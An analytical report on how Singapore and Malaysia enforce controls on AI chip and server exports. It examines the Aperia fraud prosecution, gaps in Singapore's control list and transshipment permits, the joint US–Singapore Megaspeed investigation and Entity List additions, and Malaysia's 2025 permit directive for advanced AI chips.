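A trader in Singapore who buys ten servers from a local dealer and flies them to Shenzhen has not lied if the dealer never asked where they were going. Silence is an offence only if the trader had a legal duty to speak, and an ordinary buyer probably has no duty to tell a dealer about resale plans. Big suppliers do ask about end users, largely because US rules make exporters responsible for knowing who they are. The Singapore offence therefore depends on these checks, and if the United States dropped its controls and Dell stopped asking, the same shipment to the same buyer would involve no fraud in Singapore.

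A fraud case can also fail if the supplier knows the truth. If a sales manager knows that the servers are for China and sells them without requiring a false statement, there is no misrepresentation to prosecute. If the manager helps the buyer fill in a false form, prosecutors might still argue that the buyer meant to deceive the supplier's compliance staff, but intent becomes harder to prove. This could matter here because Singapore's police treat Supermicro as having been lied to, while the US indictment of March 2026 accuses Supermicro employees of diverting servers. The police statements don't connect those employees with Aperia or Luxuriate Your Life, but defence lawyers have reason to ask what Supermicro's staff knew.

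The fraud law also doesn't cover a buyer who was honest when ordering and later changed plans. Reselling the servers might breach the purchase contract, but the Ministry of Home Affairs excludes contractual disputes without fraud or dishonesty. Nor does a cloud company commit fraud if it truthfully says it will rent out its servers and then rents them to a Chinese customer. Shanmugam spoke of false representations "within Singapore", so Singapore's prosecutors might be unable to charge a group that used a Singapore company for billing but signed its end-user forms in another country.

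The November 2026 charges close part of the first gap. Police accuse Superphi and NJ Global Financial of acquiring goods with reasonable grounds to believe they were the benefits of someone else's crime, rather than of lying to a supplier. EconoTimes reports that each company could be fined S$1 million or twice the value of the benefits, whichever is greater, on each count. Such charges let prosecutors follow servers from one buyer to the next, at least inside Singapore, but they still depend on a lie at the start of the chain. If the court finds that Aperia International didn't defraud its suppliers, the charges against the later buyers would probably fail too, because the servers would not be the proceeds of that fraud.

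### Whether AI chips are on Singapore's control list

A charge of illegal export would be simpler, but it requires a controlled item. Singapore's export control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, relies on a list of military goods and dual-use goods, which are civilian goods that also have military uses. The current list took effect on 1 December 2025. According to Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), its military part follows the 2024 munitions list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use technology. The dual-use part follows the European Union's 2024 list, which combines the items controlled by Wassenaar and three other multilateral regimes.

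Singapore's control list does not include the US rule for AI chips, which defines a controlled chip mainly by its total processing performance. None of the four multilateral export control regimes has adopted that test. In April 2025 the government sent traders Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025), which describes the controls on advanced semiconductors and AI technology as "unilateral" and distinguishes them from Singapore's own. It advises companies to screen end users and watch for unusual shipping routes, but it does not require permits for AI chips. Malaysia filled a similar gap in its list in 2025 by controlling advanced AI chips as "unlisted items", the term in the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller*.

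Some AI servers may still need a Singapore permit because the multilateral lists cover certain very fast computers and some encryption equipment. A server could fall under one of those entries whatever its score on the US measure, so an exporter would have to check each model's specifications. None of the charges announced in the Aperia case is for exporting without a permit. Prosecutors may have concluded that the servers weren't on the list, or preferred an offence with a much longer maximum sentence.

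### Permits for transit and transshipment

Even if Singapore added AI chips to its list, many shipments would still pass without a permit. Whether a shipment needs one depends largely on whether the goods leave the free trade zone, an area at a port or airport where cargo can wait without formally entering the country's customs territory.

| Movement through Singapore | Is a permit needed? |
| --- | --- |
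| Export of goods on the control list | Yes |
| Transshipment or transit of listed goods that are also on a special schedule | Yes |
| Transshipment or transit of other listed goods, with a short stay in one free trade zone | No |
| The same, but with a stay of more than 21 days for air cargo or 45 days for sea cargo, or a move between zones | Yes |
| Any of these movements, for goods that the trader knows or suspects are for weapons of mass destruction | Yes, even if the goods are not on the list |

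A pallet of listed servers that arrived by air on Monday and left for Kuala Lumpur on Thursday would fall in the third row. To cover it, the government would also have to add AI chips to the special schedules for transshipment and transit. Traders would then have to apply at least five working days before the cargo left, or before it arrived if it was in transit.

The last row is the catch-all clause, which applies to goods not on the list. *Updates to Singapore's Strategic Trade Controls*, a customs presentation (Feroz, 2025), describes it as covering goods connected with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or with missiles that can deliver them. A trader who had reason to think a server would help to design a nuclear warhead would need a permit. The clause would not require one for a server used to train a language model, and probably not for a conventional military use such as analysing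 drone footage.

Trade in goods that never enter Singapore is even harder to control. Singapore has a separate rule for brokers, who arrange sales of goods between other countries, but according to Feroz's slides it applies only to five categories of the military list, covering goods such as guns, ammunition and explosives. A Singapore firm could therefore arrange the sale of AI servers from Taiwan to Malaysia without registering as a broker, even if the servers were on the dual-use list. This gap is large because much of Nvidia's Singapore billing was for goods shipped elsewhere.

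A first conviction for moving listed goods without a permit carries up to two years in prison, compared with up to 20 years for fraud. The fine can reach three times the value of the goods, or US$300 million for a US$100 million shipment. The fraud charge is probably more serious for an individual trader, but the export offence might be more serious for a company with large assets.

### Singapore's policy on other countries' controls

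Singapore's position has changed little during the case. In an April 2026 parliamentary answer, Shanmugam said that the country would investigate only breaches of its own laws. In the same answer, the Ministry of Home Affairs said that it expected companies to take foreign export controls into account and did not condone businesses "deliberately using their association with Singapore" to get around them. Singapore Customs gives traders similar advice, but it leaves those who deal with countries under unilateral sanctions to decide for themselves "in the light of their own commercial interests".

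Singapore expects companies to comply with US export rules but does not require it. A company that ignores those rules without lying to anyone may lose its suppliers or face American penalties, but it has not necessarily done anything Singapore can punish. The April 2025 advisory threatens action against "fraudulent or dishonest practices", which fairly describes the Aperia charges, but it threatens no action in Singapore against a company that openly breaks a foreign rule.

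In November 2026 the government offered more help without changing this principle. The day after the United States announced a new licence requirement for chips going to Singapore and four other countries, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore could facilitate American checks on companies there. He also promised "clear and firm" action against businesses that used the country to circumvent foreign controls (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use, won’t allow circumvention*). It is unclear what that action could be if a business has broken no Singapore law. The two governments have also agreed to keep communicating about the investigations involving Megaspeed and Supermicro, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

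### Whether the case shows a hub enforcing on its own initiative

The origin of the case is the best evidence that a hub will act without being asked. If Shanmugam's account is right, Singapore followed up a tip it could have ignored, even though the servers may have been legal to export under its own rules. The charges are also serious, and prosecutors have gone beyond three men and a few false forms. They have charged the companies, barred the sale of an expensive house and pursued the firms that allegedly bought the servers.

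Singapore acted without being asked, but not necessarily without pressure. The raids came four weeks after the congressional letter that named Singapore, and Washington was already looking into the country's possible link to DeepSeek. Shanmugam said the Singapore investigation was independent of those concerns, and there is no evidence against that. Still, his government had an unusually strong reason to take this tip seriously, so the case is weaker evidence of how it would have handled the same tip under less US scrutiny.

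The slow pace of the prosecutions is weak evidence of reluctance. The police took 13 months to charge a fourth person, 16 months to charge a company and more than 20 months to charge the alleged buyers. Lim was charged two weeks after the US indictment of Supermicro employees, and Shi was charged three days before the new US licence requirement. These dates could be coincidences, and complicated fraud cases often take this long. Investigators had to search dozens of devices and trace money through several companies, and AsiaOne reports that they sought information relating to Supermicro. But the delay does show that a hub that depends on evidence from other countries can't act quickly enough to get the servers back.

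Detection is a greater weakness than speed. The police say the false statements to suppliers began in November 2023 and continued until February 2025, the month of the raids. Over those 15 months, three suppliers received false statements and servers moved on to new owners. As far as is publicly known, an informant exposed the scheme. A permit requirement would at least have given customs officers a record of each export and a chance to ask about the buyer before the goods left. A trader willing to lie to Dell would presumably lie on a permit form too, but would then have the harder task of keeping two sets of false papers consistent.

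The fraud law can, however, cover conduct that an export offence would not. An export permit applies to goods that physically leave Singapore, while section 424B applies to what people in Singapore tell their suppliers. If an executive in Singapore lies to Supermicro about servers shipped directly from California to Malaysia, there is no Singapore export to control, but the lie may well be fraud under Singapore law. Since most of the country's part in the chip trade is on paper, a law against false paperwork may cover more of it than a new entry on the control list would.

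To cover AI chips properly, Singapore would have to add them to its dual-use list, its transshipment and transit schedules, and its brokering order. It could do this without a UN resolution, just as it restricted exports to Russia without one in 2022. The obstacle is its policy of following multilateral lists. As long as that policy holds, a chip smuggler in Singapore who makes no false statements is unlikely to be prosecuted there.

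## Megaspeed: one firm investigated by two governments

In February 2025, the month of the Aperia arrests, Singapore's police and customs service also began investigating Megaspeed International, a cloud company that had bought very large numbers of Nvidia chips. They didn't know that the US Commerce Department had been investigating the same company since 2024. By late November 2026, neither government had announced charges against it.

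### The company and its customers

Megaspeed resembles the hypothetical cloud company whose server ended up in Malaysia. It is a Singapore company headquartered in the Marina Bay district, according to *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026). It buys Nvidia servers, installs them in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, and rents out the computing power, including to Chinese customers.

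Faisal (2026), in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*, describes Megaspeed as one of Nvidia's biggest customers. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, puts its reported purchases of high-end Nvidia chips at billions of dollars. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) mentions billion-dollar prepayments linked to rentals of AI computing power. A customer who prepays that much is probably reserving whole clusters of servers.

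Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, ran Megaspeed until August 2025. Some US officials suspect that she had ties to Chinese intelligence. Two people with knowledge of the matter said the evidence so far pointed to an informant rather than a fully trained spy, according to *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times. Reuters could not verify the espionage reports, and the Chinese government rejects them. Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage.

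Megaspeed says its business is "legitimate and lawful". It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation and maintains that no verifiable evidence supports the press reports about it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

### Moved servers and rented computing power

US officials have been investigating whether Megaspeed helped Chinese customers obtain chips that US law keeps from them. It could have done this by sending servers on to China, or by leaving them in Malaysia and letting Chinese companies use them remotely.

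Sending restricted servers to China without a licence would have broken US law. The main public evidence that Megaspeed did this is a gap of about 50,000 chips, noted by Epoch AI, between Megaspeed's apparent imports and Nvidia's count. At eight chips per server, that is more than 6,000 servers, a large number to lose track of. But the gap doesn't show where they went, and some could have been in storage or in a data centre that Nvidia didn't count.

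Renting computing power to Chinese companies was largely lawful until November 2026. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia processor could still rent time on one abroad (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). In August 2026, US officials were still working out how Chinese AI companies did this, and *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the rentals as legal.

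The US government has some room to argue that certain rentals were already unlawful. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls its November 2026 rule on remote access "a logical extension of existing controls". The headquarters test in those controls applied to chips supplied "for" a Chinese company. On a broad reading, that wording could cover a server bought specifically for one Chinese tenant, even if Megaspeed still owned it. But the Bureau also describes the remote access restrictions as new. It gave data centres already serving Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence, which would be odd if those businesses had plainly been breaking the law.

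An inspector would have to count Megaspeed's servers to test whether the company moved any. A full count would not show whether Chinese companies used them, so the inspector would also have to read the rental contracts and access logs. The rental business makes Megaspeed's purchases harder to interpret, because a cloud company with large Chinese customers has an ordinary reason to order thousands of servers for Malaysia.

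Neither activity is automatically a crime in Singapore. Singaporean investigators were looking for false declarations about server purchases and for related offences, while US investigators were looking for breaches of US export controls. Although both were investigating the same transactions, a fact that settled one case might not settle the other.

### The two official accounts

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs published its account of the case on 12 November 2026 in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued a joint statement four days later. The table combines information from both documents and adds the later US listing of Megaspeed.

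| Date | United States | Singapore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | The Commerce Department notices suspicious activity and opens an investigation | |
| February 2025 | | Police and customs open an investigation into several companies, including Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | |
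| 24 June 2025 | Officials make an end-use check at Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang | Police interview her the same day and impound her passport |
| After the check | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation | |
| 7 July 2025 | | Police and prosecutors ask US authorities for help in getting information from Supermicro |
| From September 2025 | | Police repeat the request to the Justice Department and the FBI |
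| February 2026 | | Police find insufficient evidence against Alice Huang over the declarations, warn her on another matter and return her passport |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce moves to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List | |

The US government describes the check of 24 June 2025 as an "enforcement action" carried out with Singaporean law enforcement. Singapore's ministry calls it a voluntary post-shipment verification, a type of end-use check made after goods have been delivered. Both descriptions can be accurate, because American officials needed consent to enter an office in Singapore, even if they hoped to use what they learned in a criminal case.

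The check may not have verified much. The officials carried it out at Megaspeed with Singaporean officers, so presumably in Singapore. But according to the ministry, the servers under investigation had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. Neither government reports that anyone saw a server that day. If nobody did, the officials learned about the chips only from Megaspeed's managers and documents, and would still have had to look for the chips in Malaysia.

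The ministry adds that it first learned of any US interest in Megaspeed or Alice Huang from the check. By then, the US investigation had been running for nearly six months at least, and possibly well over a year.

### Why Singapore's own records were not enough

In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, Singapore's police concluded that they could not establish that Alice Huang had committed any offence over the declarations. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue, and none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

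The police suspected that the servers had gone from Malaysia to another destination, "contrary to declarations made in Singapore". To prove that, they had to show what someone had declared and where the servers had gone. Most of the evidence of the servers' movements was abroad.

Suppose a company declares that 100 servers are going to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the police suspect that 40 went on to China. Singapore's customs records may show 100 servers arriving by air and leaving by truck, and if the company is lying carefully, its invoices will match. To check the declaration, the police need the supplier's list of serial numbers and its correspondence with the buyer. They also need Malaysia's import and export records, and someone in Malaysia to check the servers in the data centre against the list. If 40 are missing, the police still have to find out where they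 went and whether the person who made the declaration knew at the time that they would go there. Emails on a phone in Singapore might help show what that person knew, but people who have left the country have usually taken their phones.

The Aperia prosecution is easier in this respect, because prosecutors can test the alleged end-user promises against the sale of 917 servers to two other companies without knowing where the servers are now. The ministry reports no comparable resale by Megaspeed. If Megaspeed could have lied only about the final destination, Singapore had to prove what that destination was.

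The police reached one conclusion without foreign help, which was that Alice Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning, which is not a conviction, and barred her from returning to Singapore. She got her passport back on 26 February 2026, after eight months, and left the same day. The ministry says it has handled other cases in a similar way, and the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has said there was no basis for further prosecution. Still, Singapore let the most senior person within its reach leave while it was still investigating her company. It could hardly have held her passport indefinitely without a charge, but the inaccurate statements might have supported one.

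### Supermicro and the missing information

The Singapore police wanted information about Supermicro that they considered relevant to the investigation. The Ministry of Home Affairs says the company provided "limited cooperation" and that Singapore had received little information or assistance after more than a year of requests to US authorities.

Supermicro rejects this. A spokesperson said Megaspeed "is not, and has never been, a Supermicro customer" (Gerut, 2026, *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend, says Megaspeed was ‘never’ its*). The company said it had fully cooperated with US and Taiwanese officials, engaged with all of Singapore's requests and voluntarily given information to the government there.

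The two sides' statements conflict less than they seem to. A company can engage with every request and still hand over much less than the police wanted. Supermicro claimed full cooperation with the Americans and the Taiwanese, but used the weaker wording for Singapore. Its denial about Megaspeed also doesn't rule out an intermediary. The ministry says only that companies under investigation bought the servers, and servers often change hands several times before they reach a data centre. Li Ming, the fraud defendant whose company ordered servers from Supermicro, reportedly took part in major decisions at Megaspeed. That doesn't show any of those servers reached Megaspeed, but it would explain why the police wanted Supermicro's records even if no order named Megaspeed.

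The ministry describes a meeting and repeated requests. Supermicro has an office in Singapore, as Garekar notes, but the ministry does not say whether the police tried to compel that office to produce documents, or whether it would have had the relevant ones. The ministry also does not say whether Singapore made a formal request for legal assistance, which US prosecutors can use to get a court order against a company. If the meeting and requests were all Singapore tried, Supermicro may have had no legal duty to answer, and Singapore had not used its strongest option.

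### How far each government failed to share

The United States seems to have shared less information than Singapore did, although it had more to share. It began investigating first, had asked Nvidia for its sales records before the joint check, and had legal power over the American supplier whose records Singapore wanted. Yet it apparently told Singapore nothing about Megaspeed until the day of the check, four months into Singapore's own investigation. With an earlier warning, the police would at least have known which of the several companies they were investigating to examine most closely.

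US officials may have had a good reason for secrecy. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two other people over alleged diversion to China, and giving documents to a foreign police force any earlier could have alerted the suspects. This explains the officials' silence in 2025 better than their silence since, though prosecutors preparing for a trial are still likely to guard their evidence. The Justice Department hasn't offered this explanation. Asked about Singapore's complaint, it referred Garekar to its announcement of the arrests and declined to comment further. The FBI did not respond, and the State Department had nothing to add. The joint statement issued two days later did not address the complaint either.

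House Democrats are seeking records of the investigation, and lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Singapore's account of the exchange is also self-interested. The ministry published it in the week of Jensen Huang's resignation, when Singapore had good reason to show that it had been acting. The ministry didn't say whether Singapore told Washington about its own interest in Megaspeed before June 2025, shared the police interview with Alice Huang, or warned the Americans before returning her passport. The last omission matters most, because the Justice Department was by then leading a criminal investigation into her company. But neither government has mentioned a US request to keep her in Singapore.

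If the ministry's dates are right, K Shanmugam's officials had been asking about Supermicro for nine months when he told Parliament in April 2026 that the United States had not approached Singapore about the Supermicro indictment. This suggests that, at least in this investigation, Singapore lacked evidence rather than the will to investigate, although his statement alone could have been read as a sign that the government preferred not to ask.

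More information sharing might still not have led to a conviction. The Commerce Department asked for Nvidia's records in May 2025, and 18 months later the United States had not charged Megaspeed either. Those records could show what Nvidia sold and to whom, but American investigators also had to find out what happened in Malaysia.

### The Entity List additions

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties to whom exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. Bot Mutiny reports that suppliers need a licence for every item covered by US export rules, including ordinary parts and software, and that officials will presume that each application should be denied.

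| Listed under | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Singapore | Megaspeed International, Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore), Swiftdata |
| Malaysia | MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International, Speedmatrix |
| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) |

The other six companies, which news reports call "related", don't all belong to Megaspeed. Speedmatrix is a Megaspeed subsidiary, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), but Apex is a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and promises to "seek all legal avenues" against it (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). Alibaba also says that Apex "never diverted" restricted chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*), which would still be true if Apex had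 only rented computing power.

The listing is weak evidence about what Megaspeed did. A committee of officials from several US departments made the decision, without having to give the companies notice or a chance to comment. Its stated reason is a "significant risk" that the companies are, or will become, involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. The committee did not have to find that a diversion had happened. Singapore's prosecutors would have to prove a particular false statement beyond reasonable doubt, so the February finding on Alice Huang and the November listing do not contradict each other.

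The timing of the Entity List listing limited its effect. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, although Faisal found that Nvidia's directory still named the company as a cloud partner. Nvidia's "no sell" list governed only its own sales and would not have bound a server maker or a dealer in second-hand machines, whereas the Entity List does. During those 17 months, a seller who didn't know about the investigation would have had no public list to check Megaspeed against.

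The listing also does little about the servers Megaspeed already owns. It restricts what others may supply to the company, so the machines in its data centres can keep running, though they will be harder to repair. If these machines still provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, the separate remote access rule now requires a licence. The 90-day period for existing services ends in mid-February 2027.

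### The planned enforcement mechanism

Hours after the listing, on 24 November, Lawrence Wong told reporters in Canberra that Singapore was working with the US administration on information sharing and on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". Asked whether the Americans had helped enough with Singapore's own investigation, he replied: "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming." This is milder than his home affairs ministry's complaint of 12 November. According to *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong Pei Ting, 2026), he also said the two governments were still trying to find out who had ended up using Megaspeed's chips and to verify the transaction documents.

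Under this plan, Singapore would still not enforce US export controls itself, but it would help American officials do so on its territory. This might mean regular end-use checks with police present, or a standing channel for sharing company and customs records.

Singapore has a commercial reason to agree. A week earlier, the United States had announced a licence requirement for chips going there. *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) describes the Singapore government's efforts to protect lawful buyers. On 18 November the two governments agreed to follow up on arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). The United States could offer easier licences in return for information shared through the mechanism, but neither government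 has said that it will, and neither has published terms or a starting date.

In the Megaspeed case, such a mechanism would have been most useful in 2024, when the Commerce Department first became suspicious. To make a difference then, it would have had to require American investigators to tell Singapore about a suspect before finishing their own investigation, and to share suppliers' records as well as receive Singaporean ones. The prime minister's description emphasizes America's own enforcement, which suggests that the mechanism would help the United States more than Singapore's police.

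It also covers only two of the countries involved. Lawrence Wong called the work complex because Singapore lacks full information on where the chips end up. American officials would have the same problem even with complete access to Megaspeed's Singapore office, since the servers went to Malaysia.

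## Malaysia's permit rule for US-made AI chips

The servers in both the Aperia and Megaspeed investigations went on to Malaysia, so much of the evidence that Singapore's police lacked was probably there. Since July 2025 Malaysia has also had a permit rule specifically for AI chips, which Singapore does not have. Exporters apply to the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI), which also asks them for an American licence.

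### Data centres in Johor and servers passing through

Some of the servers that reach Malaysia stay there, many of them in Johor, the state next to Singapore and the country's main data centre hub. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cites industry estimates that Malaysia has 1.4 gigawatts of capacity and that about half of it serves the Chinese market. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) gives an official figure nearly 17 times as large, a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts for 117 data centres. The two figures are compatible if most of the 117 are unbuilt or unfinished, and Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) describes them as approved projects. In the first nine months of 2026 the government approved RM123.5 billion (about US$31 billion) of investment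 in data centres and cloud computing, up from RM1.25 billion in all of 2021.

The number of chips Malaysia has imported is harder to establish. Importing them requires no permit, so MITI can't count them from permit records, but the power supply gives a rough ceiling. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.4 gigawatts could run about a million of them, and the half serving China could run about 500,000. The real numbers are probably well below this, since Malaysian data centres also run social media and online shopping services. Still, the ceiling for the half serving China is not far below 663,000, Epoch AI's median estimate of the H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Chips that stay in Malaysia could therefore matter nearly as much to China as smuggled ones.

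Other servers are shipped onward from Malaysia. The best public sign of this is still the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025.

### Which chips the rule covers, and what exporters must do

Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act dates from 2010, a few years after investigators found that a Malaysian factory had made centrifuge parts for the Khan nuclear network. The act mainly controls listed goods, but Section 12 also covers unlisted goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. On 14 July 2025, the trade ministry, MITI, used that section to issue its *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025).

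The directive defines an advanced AI chip by its TPP, the US measure of computing power, and its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's main circuits in square millimetres. Its thresholds reduce to four cases:

| TPP | Performance density | Covered? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,800 or more | Any | Yes |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 or more | Yes, if made or marketed for data centres |
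| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 or more | Yes, if made or marketed for data centres |
| Under 1,600 | Any | No |

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the top threshold. The rule also covers servers containing such a chip, so a smuggler can't avoid it by shipping the chip inside a server.

The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* points out that the thresholds mirror those in the US control list. But Malaysia copied only the general thresholds. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below them, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, so the Malaysian rule does not cover it. Three months before Malaysia issued the directive, the United States began requiring a licence for H20s going to China.

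The rule applies to exports, transshipment and transit, including through free zones. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* requires a company to email a form to the ministry at least 30 days before the goods move. The form asks for the chip model, quantity, end user, final destination and carrier. Officials then decide whether the shipment needs a permit. The rule is much stricter than Singapore's system, which exempts many short stays in a free trade zone, even for listed goods.

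An individual who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both. A company faces a fine of up to RM20 million, and all these maximums are halved if the breach was unintentional. RM20 million is about US$5 million, or the price of 25 servers with eight H100s each. A company caught with several hundred servers could lose more if they were seized than it would from the fine.

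### Whether every shipment needs a permit

The ministry has described the duty to notify in three different ways.

| Document | Chips | When the exporter has to notify MITI or get a permit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive | Any above the thresholds | If the exporter knows or has reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction |
| Press statement | High-performance chips of US origin | For all exports, transshipments and transits |
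| Guideline | Any above the thresholds, or where the exporter can't tell | Before every shipment, after which officials decide whether it needs a permit |

The broad wording in the second row comes from MITI's announcement of the rule, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025). The ministry kept to the broad version in a statement of 13 November 2026, which AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reproduces in part. It said that companies moving such chips out of or through Malaysia must first obtain a permit.

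A court might read the rule narrowly. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a note from a Malaysian law firm, concludes that on a plain reading an exporter with no reason to suspect a weapons link has no duty to notify. A trader who sends 100 H100s from Johor to a Shenzhen company that wants to train a shopping assistant would be ignoring the ministry's guideline, but the penalties are for breaching section 12 itself, which requires knowledge or reasonable suspicion. Baker McKenzie makes a similar point about sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

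Prosecutors would have one way around this, because the act's definition of "restricted activity" includes dealing with anyone engaged in weapons of mass destruction work, whatever the goods are for. If the buyer in Shenzhen also supplied a missile laboratory, and the trader had reason to suspect it, the trader could not argue in defence that the chips were for a shopping assistant.

On the narrow reading, Malaysia's rule is similar to Singapore's catch-all clause, which has the same limit. Malaysia would still have given exporters a clear warning about AI chips and a form for identifying the end user.

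Putting the chips on Malaysia's list of strategic items would remove doubt about whether they need a permit, because listed goods need one regardless of what the exporter knows. In July 2025 the ministry said it was considering this and described the directive as a way to close gaps in the meantime, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025). A year later, Malaysia told the World Trade Organization that it still controlled the chips as unlisted goods, according to the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026).

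### How a foreign licence became a Malaysian requirement

The directive requires a permit application to include a re-export licence from the country where the chips originated. The ministry's form lists "The US Re-export License (if applicable)" among the attachments. Malaysian officials can therefore ask the exporter for the American document instead of working out whether American policy currently allows a certain chip to go to a certain buyer. If Washington has refused a licence, the exporter can't complete the application, and shipping the chips anyway may be a crime in Malaysia.

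A trader who flies ten servers from Malaysia to Shenzhen has to name the buyer and, where US law requires a licence, produce the licence. A trader who discloses nothing risks prosecution under the Strategic Trade Act. Describing the servers falsely to customs is a separate offence under the Customs Act 1967. In Singapore, a trader who makes the same shipment without making false statements has probably committed no offence.

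Malaysia's stated policy is nevertheless almost the same as Singapore's. In its November 2026 statement, MITI said that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls but expects companies to take them into account. The ministry can say this because breaking the permit rule is an offence under Malaysian law. In its notification to the World Trade Organization, Malaysia justified the rule partly by citing UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to control goods related to weapons of mass destruction. Citing the resolution gives the rule a multilateral basis, even though it is modelled on American thresholds, but also ties it to weapons, which is the source of the legal doubt.

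In October 2025, Malaysia and the United States signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade that could go further than the permit rule. The agreement is mostly about tariffs, but in its export control article Malaysia commits to align with unilateral American controls through its own regulatory process and to stop its companies from undermining them. The commitment would cover far more than AI chips and would follow the American rules as they change.

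It is unclear how much force that article now has. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told Parliament on 1 December 2026 that an American condition on investors was "subject to the existing agreements" and that negotiations were continuing. He didn't say whether the export control article was in force. MITI's refusal to enforce unilateral controls suggests that the government doesn't treat the article as a general duty to apply American law, though officials could argue that aligning Malaysian rules with American ones is different from enforcing American law.

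### The police inquiry and the customs review

Malaysian police began investigating the alleged diversion of AI chips in April 2025, three months before the permit rule. The home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, said they were looking at whether Malaysia had served as a transit hub and whether local proxy companies were involved. Other agencies taking part include customs, the tax authority and the central bank, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026) reports that after 19 months, Saifuddin declined to say whether police had found evidence to support the allegations.

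Other ministers sounded less concerned. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later his ministry, MITI, said it had never cleared either company and was checking with customs whether they had re-exported any chips. The police may have been investigating other companies. But if MITI, which leads the task force, started checking Speedmatrix's exports only in November 2026, it was very late, as Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025.

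Anwar also said that Malaysia had received no formal request about Megaspeed from Singapore or the United States. Singapore was short of evidence about servers in Malaysia, and its home affairs minister said in March 2025 that his government had asked Malaysia for information. However, that request was about the servers in the Aperia case and may have been informal.

On 19 November the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told Parliament that Malaysia would review whether chips brought into or routed through the country had been re-exported lawfully (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The government has not announced a result. The ministry's statement and Saifuddin's remarks that month included no count of permits granted or refused, seizures or prosecutions. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether smugglers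 have stopped using Malaysia or are still moving chips through it without applying for permits.

The permit rule, which took effect on 14 July 2025, won't help much with the older cases. Aperia's alleged false statements ended in February 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. Malaysia's constitution bars punishment for acts that were lawful at the time, so for any server that left Malaysia before the rule took effect, prosecutors would need to prove that a customs declaration was false, that the item was already on the strategic list, or that there was a weapons link.

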